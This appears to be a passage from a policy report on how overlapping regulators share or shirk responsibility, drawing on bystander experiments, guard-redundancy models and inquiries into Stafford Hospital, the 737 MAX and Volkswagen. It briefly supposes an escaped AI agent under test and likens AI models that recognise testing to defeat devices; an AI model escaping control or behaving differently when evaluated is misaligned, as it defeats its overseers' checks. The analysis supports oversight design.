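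Each trial had only one real participant, so the experiment measured each person's readiness to act and could not measure whether a group would have helped. A rough estimate is possible if people decide independently. With two people who each act 62% of the time, at least one will help 86% of the time (1 − 0.38²). With five who each act 31% of the time, the figure is 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). The best-known demonstration of diffusion of responsibility is therefore consistent with extra bystanders neither raising nor lowering the victim's chances much.

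*Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) used street-camera footage to study how whole groups responded to public fights and arguments in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten incidents, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Help was more likely when more people were present. The study counted even a calming touch as intervention, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*. It took place near bars and restaurants, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. It also can't show that the larger crowds caused the extra help.

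Other research on dangerous situations is broadly consistent with the footage. A 2011 meta-analysis cited in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* found that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can make a person more willing to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that bystanders calm a conflict more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate.

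Great danger alone is not a reason to expect the same of regulators. People in a street can all see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in, but an AI institute may have only an ambiguous test result and no idea what its counterparts are doing. When the evidence is ambiguous, people tend to read others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The Copenhagen experiment excluded this effect by telling bystanders exactly how much the victim was losing. If five agencies have each seen a slightly worrying report and none has spoken, each may take the others' silence as reassurance. Pooling the reports would help with this problem, but it would help less if all five already knew of the danger and were waiting for somebody else to take on the burden of acting.

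### Double checks

Regulators who review the same evidence are more like colleagues who check each other's work than a crowd in the street. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had people search circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected the boards. The robot was usually right but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent similar time and looked over almost all of each board, so the second group may have paid less attention to what they were looking at. An audit of the hours an agency spends on a review would not detect this kind of decline.

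Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. Only 1% were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose already calculated. The study found no clear link between these compulsory checks and fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to do an optional check, though those nurses may have been more careful anyway. An AI institute that sends its conclusions to a second institute along with the test data makes an independent check less likely. It could instead send the data first, and its conclusions after the second institute has reached its own.

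A failed double check can be worse than none if the first person relies on it. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two American army helicopters and killed 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the helicopters were. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot couldn't see them clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters, and that each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly. Two agencies could make the same mistake if one reported that it had "reviewed" a model and the other took this to mean that the first had found the model safe.

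The cause is often harder to establish. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Norman suspects that there were too many reviewers for any to be thorough. They may also have worked from the same faulty drawings, a common-cause failure, in which case having fewer reviewers would not have helped.

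### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could reduce security in three ways:

1. An extra guard may cause a common-cause failure, for example by secretly working for the attackers.
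2. Guards may shirk, meaning that each does less because others are on duty.
3. Managers may overcompensate by taking more risks because they feel well protected.

In AI governance, overcompensation would occur if a developer released a riskier model, or a government dropped a planned law, because so many institutes were watching.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A lone guard is 75% effective, and every guard loses 15 percentage points for each one added. If n is the number of guards,

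effectiveness of each = 0.75 − 0.15(n − 1)

and

effectiveness of the group = 1 − (1 − effectiveness of each)ⁿ.

Two guards, each 60% effective, together stop 84% of attacks. But each guard becomes less effective as more are added, so three stop 83%, five stop 56%, and six stop none.

The collapse comes from subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) instead cut every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level for each guard added, so two guards are each 64% effective and three are each 54% effective. The table compares the two versions with a milder 5% loss, which Bunn also considered, and with no shirking.

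| Loss for each added guard | 1 guard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| 15% of the current level | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| 5% of the current level | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| None | 75% | 94% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With the 15% proportional loss, the group performs best with five guards and declines slowly after that, to about 85% with ten. Bunn thought a proportional loss more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that the sixth guard makes the rest useless. But nobody had published data on the real curve, so how many guards are too many can't be determined from either version.

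The circuit-board experiment gives one measurement of the first step on a similar curve, the loss from adding one partner. People found 84% of the defects the robot missed when they worked alone and 66% when they worked after it, a loss of 18 percentage points, or about 21% of the original level. That is somewhat more than Sagan's or Bunn's 15%. Because the experiment tested only one partner, a robot, it cannot show whether the loss would continue at the same rate with more partners.

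More guards may also make each one braver. Guards at some American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a serious attack because they had no hope of winning. Bunn drew a curve in which a lone guard is only 10% effective but becomes more effective as others join, so that nine together stop almost every attack. A small regulator facing one of the world's most valuable companies may be in the same position, afraid to order a recall alone but willing to do so on the same day as four others. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't allow for extra bodies strengthening the first in this way.

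Bunn also noted that rapid expansion makes employers compete for the same recruits and lower their standards. If ten governments set up AI institutes at once, they will draw on a small pool of specialists, and a new institute may weaken an existing one by hiring its staff. Adding bodies in this way does not increase the amount of expert work.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer, with managers who keep hiring guards until they feel secure. Insiders working for the attackers reduced security. Shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse, because managers hired more people to compensate. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. Ghaffarzadegan therefore regarded two of the three mechanisms as supported.

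The simulation's result depends on a specific assumption about shirking. In the equations of an earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan let each guard's effectiveness fall to 70% when there were a fifth more guards than necessary, but never below 55%. If a plant needs ten guards working at full effectiveness, twelve guards do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. Shirking seems harmless in the long run because the managers can keep hiring until the extra guards make up for it. A government that stopped after adding one or two bodies could be left with less protection than it had before.

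### Why agencies leave problems to one another

The American legal scholar William Buzbee applied similar reasoning to government agencies in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), which named the regulatory commons problem and explained it by incentives. When dozens of authorities could address a harm such as urban sprawl, one that acts bears the political burden but shares the benefit with its neighbours. Voters don't know whom to blame if nothing happens, so even a politician who wants their approval has little reason to take up the problem. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, c is high and each authority's share of v is small.

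In *Duplicative Delegations* (2011), Jason Marisam argues that when Congress gives agencies the same or similar jobs, they usually avoid doing the work twice. Their budgets are limited, so they prefer tasks that no one else performs, and the White House and Congress dislike paying for the same thing twice. Agencies also make agreements to divide a shared field. Ostrom and colleagues found a similar pattern among police departments, which mostly alternated or took different parts of a job.

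The authorities Buzbee describes may leave a problem with nobody in charge, while the agencies Marisam describes may cover it competently but have no backup. An analyst can't tell which has happened from the text of two statutes with overlapping mandates. The analyst would need to see any agreement between the agencies and find out whether the agency that gave up the task still has people who can do it. Both arguments concern bodies within one country, where a president or legislature can at least order somebody to act.

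### Incentives to check for the escaped agent

In the German version of the example, at least four bodies could take the first serious step once they knew of the break-in. Each has some reason to act and some reason to think another will. The entries in the table are inferences from the bodies' powers and funding, and an analyst should test them in interviews.

| Body | What it gains by acting | What acting may cost | To whom it might leave the matter |
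|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Protects people in its market and shows that it can enforce the Act | A court case over the research exemption | The German authorities, as the case looks like a break-in |
| UK AI Security Institute | Learns about a new kind of failure | The developer's goodwill, on which its access depends | The US centre, as the developer is American |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Learns about a new kind of failure | The developer's goodwill | The AI Office, as the victims are in Europe |
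| German cybersecurity agency | Protects hospitals in its own country | Mainly staff time | The AI Office, for anything that concerns the model |

The cybersecurity agency would benefit the most relative to the effort of acting and will probably act, but it may only secure the hospitals' computers. All four bodies could reasonably expect another to take charge of the model itself.

How likely a body is to leave the work to another depends most on how much of the blame it would take if nobody acted. It also depends on whether its officials rely on the developer for access, funding or future jobs, since they would then have more to lose by acting. Another factor is whether the body can find out what the others have done, because one that knows the others are idle is in the same position as a sole body. What the body thinks of the others' competence also matters, as does whether it could withstand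 the developer's lawyers without allies.

In the Indonesian version, suppose that the British and American institutes both learn of the escape, that no one has told Indonesia, and that offending the developer would harm each institute half as much as giving the warning would benefit it. The volunteer's dilemma predicts a 25% chance that neither will warn Indonesia, although either would if it were the only one that knew. A phone call in which one of them agreed to give the warning would solve the problem. If offending the developer would harm each institute more than the warning would benefit it, the call would not help, because neither would have warned Indonesia even alone.

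An analyst can look for such gaps before an incident by separately asking an official at each body who would act in the first 24 hours and what they would do. If the British official names the Americans and the American official names the AI Office, each is leaving the work to another. Officials may overstate what their bodies would do. Bunn recommended measuring guards' performance in mock attacks designed by outsiders, because guard forces were unlikely to admit that they might shirk. He also noted that guards know when such a test is under way, so the tests are less likely to reveal shirking. For AI bodies, an unannounced drill would be more informative. The organisers could send all four the same realistic report of an escaped agent and record which of them acted before hearing from the others.

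## Learning from regulators that shared responsibility

Most of the experiments on volunteering and double checks involved individuals, often playing for small sums of money. Regulators have lawyers, as well as budgets and reputations to protect, so they may behave differently. Public inquiries provide the most detailed evidence of how regulators behave, because investigators can read the e-mails and ask officials what they thought everyone else was doing. The cases here involve a hospital in England, an American airliner and a German carmaker. In each, several bodies had authority over the same danger, and some of them could have acted well before anyone did.

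### Mid Staffordshire hospital, 2005–2009

Patients at Stafford Hospital suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. Some were so thirsty that they drank from flower vases, and many received the wrong medicines. A public inquiry under Robert Francis reported in February 2013 and put most of the blame on the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital. The prime minister, David Cameron, summarised the findings for Parliament the same day (Hansard, *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)*, 2013).

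Many outside bodies could have stepped in. The local primary care trust bought treatment from the hospital with public money, and a strategic health authority supervised the health service across the region. The Healthcare Commission inspected the quality of care. Another regulator, Monitor, decided which hospitals should have the greater independence of "foundation trust" status, and could intervene in those that had it. The Health and Safety Executive could prosecute, and the professional regulators could bar doctors and nurses from practising.

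Francis gave several causes for the failure of this wider system. One was the assumption that monitoring or intervening was somebody else's job. The clearest example is the primary care trust, which, according to Cameron, "assumed others were taking responsibility" and so hardly tried to find out how well the hospital was treating people. It would therefore have had little to tell the other bodies even if they had asked.

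A second cause was that agencies did not share their concerns. In February 2008 Monitor granted the hospital foundation status without knowing that staff at the Healthcare Commission were worried about its death rates. The commission opened a formal investigation the next month. Ed Miliband, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that the two regulators should have worked together much more closely. Both were doing their own jobs, and one phone call between them might have delayed the decision. A duty to share information would have helped here, but it would have done little for the primary care trust, which first needed to be told that collecting the information was its job.

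Repeated reorganisation was a third problem. In 2006 the government cut the number of primary care trusts in England from 303 to 152 and merged the strategic health authorities, so the new bodies overseeing Stafford lacked much of their predecessors' knowledge. Francis also found that two attempts in ten years to replace the community health councils, which had represented patients, had left patients with a weaker voice. This is poor evidence against overlap, since a sole regulator can also lose knowledge in a merger.

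None of these causes explains why bodies that had evidence failed to act on it. In a 2006 survey, only about a quarter of the hospital's staff said they would want a relative treated there. In 2007, when published statistics showed an unusually high death rate, the trust blamed errors in how it had coded patients' illnesses. The explanation was plausible because coding errors do distort such figures, and accepting it meant nobody had to investigate.

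Francis gave bereaved relatives' persistent complaints most of the credit for exposing the neglect. The Healthcare Commission was the first official body to act effectively. It had its own analysis of the death rates, did not accept that coding explained them, and could investigate without anyone's permission. But its investigation took a year, and Francis thought that patients remained at risk in the meantime. Monitor held the main powers to change how the hospital was run.

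Some of the remedies reduced the overlap. Francis recommended a single regulator for both the quality of care and the running of hospitals. He also thought the Health and Safety Executive was too distant from hospitals to lead on prosecutions, and wanted the Care Quality Commission, which had replaced the Healthcare Commission, to take them over. That change came in 2015. He did not want another complete reorganisation, though, because the health service had already had so many.

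### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. On both flights a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

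Every country decides which aircraft may use its airspace, so dozens of authorities could have examined MCAS before either crash, but they relied heavily on the country of manufacture. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its own approval in 2017, but under an agreement with the United States it examined only selected features closely and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft's safety did not learn of the change. The separate approvals therefore rested largely on Boeing's own analysis.

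After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed, among other things, "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). A 2019 technical review, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, also concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. This supports the committee's finding, which might otherwise seem partisan because the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

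The regulators' conduct between the crashes is at least as troubling. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the estimate became public only a year later. Foreign authorities could have grounded the aircraft without the estimate, but for more than four months none of the major ones did.

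After the second crash they acted quickly.

| Date in March 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashes |
| 11 | China grounds the 737 MAX, and Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other authorities that it still considers the aircraft airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA suspend flights. The FAA repeats that it sees no basis for grounding |
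| 13 | Canada bans the aircraft, and the United States grounds it later the same day |

On 12 March the FAA also said that no other authority had given it data that would justify action, which was probably true. China's regulator cited the fact that two newly delivered aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, which was already widely known. Canada cited satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA soon relied on such data too. So the authorities that moved first mostly knew no more than the FAA but required less proof, perhaps because they had not led the certification and Boeing was a foreign company to them.

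The formulas for adding a second body leave out this benefit because they treat each body as either noticing a danger or missing it. Bodies can also look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough to act on. This benefit comes with more false alarms. If the two crashes had turned out to have unrelated causes, China and Europe would have grounded hundreds of flights unnecessarily.

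There were also fewer independent judgments than groundings, because each grounding made the next easier to defend, much as Bunn's nuclear guards were braver when they were with others. A foreign ban applied only in the airspace of the country that imposed it, so American airlines kept carrying passengers in the aircraft for two days after China had stopped. EASA later examined the redesigned aircraft for itself and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some extra requirements.

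### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The full pollution controls ran only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Both American and European law banned such "defeat devices".

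Although the EU had 28 national authorities that could approve cars, only one had real power over any given car, and the manufacturer chose which one. An approval from any authority was valid throughout the EU, but only the authority that had issued it could effectively withdraw it, as Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) explained in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, after a year-long inquiry by the European Parliament. The manufacturer also chose the laboratory, which often ran the tests on the manufacturer's own premises.

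Officials had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Nearly everyone put this down to an unrealistic test and to companies tuning their cars to pass it. The European Commission's own research centre came closer to the truth in April 2012, when an e-mail described a diesel car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C and whose behaviour depended for at least 20 minutes on its starting temperature. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning that the car was built to beat the test. Nobody followed this up, and the department's two most senior people later said that they had not been told. The inquiry's account doesn't name the make of car, so the e-mail was a lead, not proof of what Volkswagen had done.

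Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that each level of government left the search to another, or at least did not take it up:

- The Commission read the law as making the investigation of defeat devices solely the member states' duty. It had to oversee how they enforced the ban, but it asked them for no information, and it never used a power to request details of how emission controls worked at low temperatures.
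- The national authorities ran only the standard test. Several said that no method existed for finding defeat devices, although the law let them run other tests.
- Governments were supposed to tell the Commission which bodies checked cars already on the market. Some of the bodies they named did not know that they had the job.

No European authority searched for a defeat device before September 2015. Deference was one reason, and politics was probably another. Gieseke and Gerbrandy also blamed delays in introducing road tests on industry pressure and governments' wish to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis. A government that did not want to burden its carmakers might have looked no harder even if its authority had been the only one in Europe. If so, overlap wasn't the whole cause, though it did give each body another to blame.

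The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. Its researchers had seen reports of European diesels that passed the test but polluted heavily on the road, and it paid West Virginia University to measure diesels in the United States. The team tested a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 outside the laboratory. Some of the cars far exceeded the emissions limits, but the BMW met its targets, which suggested that the technology was not to blame.

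Yacobucci (2015) told Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that official American checks had also missed the cheating. Carmakers had to test cars after selling them, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year, but neither programme revealed a problem. The Americans did better than the Europeans mainly in how they responded to the university's figures.

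Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a recall. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which has its own laboratory and its own legal authority over cars sold in the state, tested cars after the recall and found that they still polluted too much. CARB and the EPA then refused to certify the next year's diesels until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company confessed in early September 2015. On 18 September the agencies publicly accused it in a case covering about 482,000 cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. CARB later rejected the company's recall plan and issued its own violation notice, according to its *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

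The two agencies shared their results, so they were not independent checks on each other. Having two still helped, because either could have held up Volkswagen's sales in its own territory if the other had lost interest.

European governments began testing after the confession, but the old division of powers immediately hindered them. The German authority concluded that some Fiat Chrysler cars had an illegal device. Italy, which had approved those cars, disagreed, so the matter went to mediation. When the inquiry reported in March 2017, no member state had fined a carmaker or withdrawn an approval over the affair. The EU then changed the law, and since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

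The case resembles that of AI models that recognise when they are being tested. The remedy partly carries over, since a tester who varies the conditions is harder to fool than one who always follows a published procedure. But the university could obtain the cars because they were already on the road. Outside researchers can similarly buy access to a released AI model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. An accidental discovery like the one that saved the American regulators is therefore much less likely for the escaped agent, which was still under test.

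### Testing whether independent evidence made the difference

In these cases, overlap seems to work when the second body has its own evidence and can act alone, and to fail when it relies on the first body's finding. The table shows whether this holds for each body.

| Body and period | Own evidence of the danger | Power to act alone | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care trust, before 2008 | Very little | Some, as the buyer of care | Assumed that others were responsible |
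| Healthcare Commission, 2008–2009 | Yes | To investigate and report | Exposed the neglect, after a year |
| Foreign aviation authorities, 2017 | Little | Yes, in their own airspace | Accepted most of the FAA's findings |
| Foreign aviation authorities, 11–12 March 2019 | Little that the FAA lacked | Yes, in their own airspace | Grounded the aircraft before the FAA |
| European Commission's research centre, 2008–2013 | Yes | No | Told colleagues, who did not follow it up |
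| European approval authorities, before September 2015 | Some, in at least four countries | Only over cars they had approved | Did not search |
| West Virginia researchers | Yes | No | Published results that reached the US agencies |
| California and the EPA, 2014–2015 | Yes, from follow-up tests | Yes | Forced a confession |

California and the EPA fit the pattern best, though the primary care trust and the foreign authorities of 2017 also fit. The groundings of March 2019 don't fit, because the authorities that ordered them had the power to act but hardly any evidence of their own, and still acted before the FAA. Two crashes had already made the danger obvious, so the authorities didn't need their own evidence to notice it. Independent evidence probably matters most while a danger is still hidden, so that is when a second check on an AI model would be most useful.

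European approval authorities show that evidence and power are not enough if officials do not want to know. Gieseke and Gerbrandy concluded that at least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence of cars whose pollution controls were suited to the test rather than the road. Some of these countries had approved cars that they could have investigated. The research centre also had evidence, and other parts of the same institution had the power to question governments, but the officials who received the warning did nothing about it. Like the centre, the West Virginia team had no power of its own, but it gave its results to agencies that were willing to use them.

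The regulator in the company's home country was slower in both international cases, since the FAA trailed foreign authorities on Boeing and Germany did not catch Volkswagen. This suggests that a foreign body makes a better backup than a second domestic one, because it has less reason to protect the company. However, American agencies do pursue American firms over defeat devices. Yacobucci lists earlier cases against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Caterpillar. Still, most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and there is some reason to doubt a coverage table if every body with real power is in the developer's own country.

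Each case also had an innocent explanation, which was usually partly true. Hospitals do miscode illnesses, and the European laboratory test was out of date. After the Lion Air crash, attention went to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' response, and both had played some part. Several bodies can accept the same innocent explanation without deferring to one another. This is closer to a common-cause failure, and making one of them the lead body would not fix it. Somebody must be responsible for testing the explanation, as California did when it measured the recalled cars' emissions.

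### What disasters can't show

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong. When a second body catches a mistake early, there is usually no inquiry and often no news story, so a collection of disasters leaves out most of the successes.

An inquiry into a single disaster could be misleading about how well overlap works, as the earlier figures show. Suppose that 1,000 dangers arise and each of two bodies independently catches 80% of them. The first misses 200, the second catches 160 of those, and 40 get past both. If the second body instead nearly always copies the first and catches only 10 of the 200, 190 get past both. Overlap works well in the first case and hardly at all in the second, but an inquiry into any single disaster would find in either case that both bodies had failed. Investigators could distinguish the two cases only by comparing the number of dangers that both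 bodies missed with the number that the first missed.

For the same reason, the cases can't show how often deference does harm. Aviation authorities have accepted one another's findings on many aircraft that proved safe, and repeating every test would take each of them enormous effort. Investigators also read the file already knowing the outcome. The 2012 e-mail about the diesel car looks damning now, but officials may have received many other e-mails about odd results that turned out to be unimportant.

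Comparisons within a case are somewhat safer. Many of the same aviation authorities accepted the 737 MAX in 2017 and grounded it in 2019, so differences between countries can't explain the change, though everybody was more alert after two crashes. The same company sold diesel cars with the same kind of software in Europe and America, though American emissions limits were stricter. A proper estimate would need a random sample of ordinary decisions, including those that turned out well. For example, researchers could take 200 foreign approvals of aircraft and count how often the second authority demanded a change that the first had not. There have been too few formal decisions about AI to do quite the same yet, but AI bodies could start keeping the records now.

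### Signs of deference in the records

Minutes, e-mails and approval files can show that one regulator is deferring to another before a disaster exposes it. None of the signs below proves that anything is wrong, because relying on a competent colleague is often sensible, but each is a reason to ask what the second body would have done if the first had been mistaken. Checking files from quiet years also helps, because a sign that is just as common when things go well is a weak warning.

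1. The file records another body's approval but no test, question or calculation of the second body's own. If an AI institute's assessment consists mostly of the developer's results, the same applies.
2. Every approval follows the first body's, and the second body has never asked for a change or refused. It may be working with an excellent partner, but past disagreements would be better evidence that it checks.
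3. Somebody reports a worrying result, a colleague agrees that it is worrying, and the correspondence ends. Look for the name of a person who had to do something next, and a date.
4. A body has a power to demand information that it has never used, like the Commission's power over emission controls at low temperatures.
5. Two bodies describe the same task as the other's responsibility, or a body is surprised to learn that it has been given one.
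6. Officials say that they are waiting for guidance before they enforce a rule already in force. After the Volkswagen scandal, national authorities waited for the Commission to explain the exceptions to the ban, and its guidance appeared in January 2017.
7. A body makes a major decision without asking whether another has concerns, as Monitor did when it promoted the Stafford hospital. The reply matters less than whether anyone sent the question.
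8. Officials treat the silence of other bodies as evidence of safety. The FAA's remark that nobody had sent it data came one day before it grounded the 737 MAX.
9. The file adopts the company's explanation for an odd result, and nobody has tested it.
10. After a merger or a change of staff, the new team has the old body's duties but no list of its unresolved concerns.

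## Measuring deference between international organisations

In *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018), the political scientist Tyler Pratt looked for deference in the routine documents of international organisations, whether or not anything had gone wrong. His figures therefore include cases in which deference did no harm, whereas investigators usually search a regulator's files for deference only after a disaster. The figures show which organisations accept one another's authority and how often, but they provide little evidence of whether a danger went unnoticed as a result.

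### Why organisations defer

When two organisations have authority over the same subject, their rules may conflict, and governments can choose whichever suits them. The organisations could agree on one set of rules, but that is slow when they have different members and voting procedures. Accepting the other's rules and concentrating on something else is easier. The UN Security Council, for example, accepted counterterrorism rules written by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

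Pratt expected organisations to defer to one another for reasons of efficiency and power. An organisation that can bind its members gains from borrowing the work of one that has technical experts, and strong states can press for the rules of the organisations they belong to. Neither motive requires anyone to check whether the borrowed rule is right. The European aviation agency gained this kind of efficiency when it accepted American findings on the 737 MAX.

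### How Pratt counted deference

An early draft of the project, Pratt (2015), *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, included an organisation only if its formal mandate covered the subject or it actively regulated its members' conduct on it. Organisations that had only condemned terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not qualify. Pratt then gathered every public document that the chosen organisations had produced on the subject, more than 2,000 in total, including treaties, resolutions, technical guidelines and reports of election-monitoring missions.

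Whenever one organisation's document mentioned another organisation, he gave the mention a score:

1. a passing mention on some other subject
2. a mention of the other's rules or activities on this subject
3. an attempt to coordinate with the other
4. joint work, or an endorsement of the other's rules
5. explicit acceptance of the other's authority.

Deference is the fifth category. The Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC deferred to the UN Security Council in 2002, for example, when it declared that its members were carrying out measures the Council had called for. For each pair of organisations in each year, the published study measured the share of one organisation's documents that deferred to the other.

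| Field | Organisations | Years | Instances of deference | Average share of documents that deferred to a given organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterterrorism | 16 | 1999–2013 | 740 | 7.3% |
| Election monitoring | 10 | 1989–2013 | 426 | 3.6% |
| Intellectual property | 6 | 1994–2013 | 110 | 6.9% |

The study's own summary reverses the labels of the last two rows, almost certainly by mistake. In the summary, the group of six averages 178 member states, which fits the nearly universal organisations that deal with intellectual property, such as the World Health Organization, but not election monitors, most of which are regional. The 2015 draft also lists ten election monitors and six intellectual-property organisations.

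The percentages look low because each covers only one pair of organisations. A counterterrorism organisation could defer to up to 15 others, and 7.3% for each adds up to about one instance per document, so explicit deference was routine.

The count leaves out unstated deference. The primary care trust at Stafford, for example, merely assumed that others were watching the hospital, and that assumption would have scored zero on this scale. The count can also overstate deference, because an organisation can formally accept another's rule and still test for itself whether the rule works.

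### What predicted deference

In all three versions of Pratt's statistical analysis, organisations deferred more to those with more major powers among their members. Assuming he used the usual logistic curve for proportions, three extra major powers would raise the share of documents that defer from about 6% to about 11%.

The evidence that organisations defer for efficiency is more mixed. They deferred more to organisations that could take decisions easily, and also when one of the pair could make binding rules and the other had technical expertise, but each result was clear in only two of the three versions. Technical capacity alone had a clear effect in only one version, and budgets made no clear difference.

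A correction published in 2018 did not change these findings. The journal had omitted the asterisks marking several results in the main table as unlikely to be due to chance, so readers could have thought the evidence weaker than it was.

When one organisation defers to another, anyone relying on it as a backup loses the second check. This loss can be worse if organisations defer to the most powerful rather than the most competent, because the remaining checker may be the less competent of the two.

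Pratt also found that organisations tended to defer to those that deferred to them. This could be a sensible exchange, in which one organisation leaves aviation security to the other and takes on terrorist financing in return. It could also mean that each is leaving the same task to the other. A count of documents does not distinguish these cases, so an analyst who finds mutual deference between AI bodies should check which task each has given up.

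Organisations with few members in common are less likely to coordinate at all. In the 2015 draft, pairs with above-average membership overlap scored 1.03 on the scale from 0 to 5, and the other pairs scored 0.20. WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI share few members, so they will probably defer little to each other. That keeps their judgments independent, but they are also unlikely to share what they learn.

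### Covering more ground with one check each

Pratt reports that organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to make rules on separate parts of the subject. This supports his view that deference goes with a division of labour, but it doesn't establish which came first. Organisations that already work on different things have less to fight over, so they may find it easier to defer.

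The measure of specialisation is also rough. For counterterrorism, a computer program sorted the words of the documents into ten topics by which words tended to occur together. Some of these topics are real subjects, such as nuclear and transport security, but another consists of words like "article", "shall" and "offence", which are typical of any legal text. Two organisations could therefore seem to specialise in different subjects only because one writes treaties and the other writes reports.

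Even so, a division of labour can protect people better than duplication when staff are scarce. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of danger, one of them catastrophic. Two organisations each have enough staff to examine five kinds, and each independently catches 80% of the dangers it examines.

| Arrangement | Kinds examined | Share of all dangers caught | Share of catastrophic dangers missed |
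|---|---|---|---|
| Both examine the same five kinds, including the catastrophic one | 5 | 48% | 4% |
| Each examines a different five | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| Both examine the catastrophic kind and divide the others | 9 | 74% | 4% |

Complete specialisation catches the most dangers but misses five times as many catastrophic ones as double coverage does. If organisations overlap only on catastrophic dangers, those still get a second check, but one lesser kind of danger goes unexamined. Pratt treats duplication mainly as waste, though he grants that some may be desirable. His example is APEC and a Southeast Asian forum, which each ran workshops on cyberterrorism in 2011 and early 2012. A second workshop on the same subject does teach little, but a second test of a dangerous AI model could prevent a disaster.

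His data can't show whether deference causes gaps, because he recorded who accepted whose rules but not whether the work was done. A follow-up study could take a random sample of the instances of deference, identify the task that one organisation left to another in each, and check whether the second organisation did it within, say, two years. There was a gap if it didn't do the task, and if it did the task alone, the task was covered but had no backup.

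### Hierarchy and specialisation

Henning and Pratt (2021), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, sort regime complexes by hierarchy and differentiation. Hierarchy is how far institutions recognise another's right to make the definitive rules, and differentiation is how far they do different jobs. Their definition of a regime complex is wider than the one used so far because it allows for a recognised hierarchy.

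| Hierarchy | Jobs | Example | What Henning and Pratt expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Different | Financial regulation | Consistent rules and good compliance |
| Strong | Similar | Peacekeeping | Some conflict, which the leading institution restrains |
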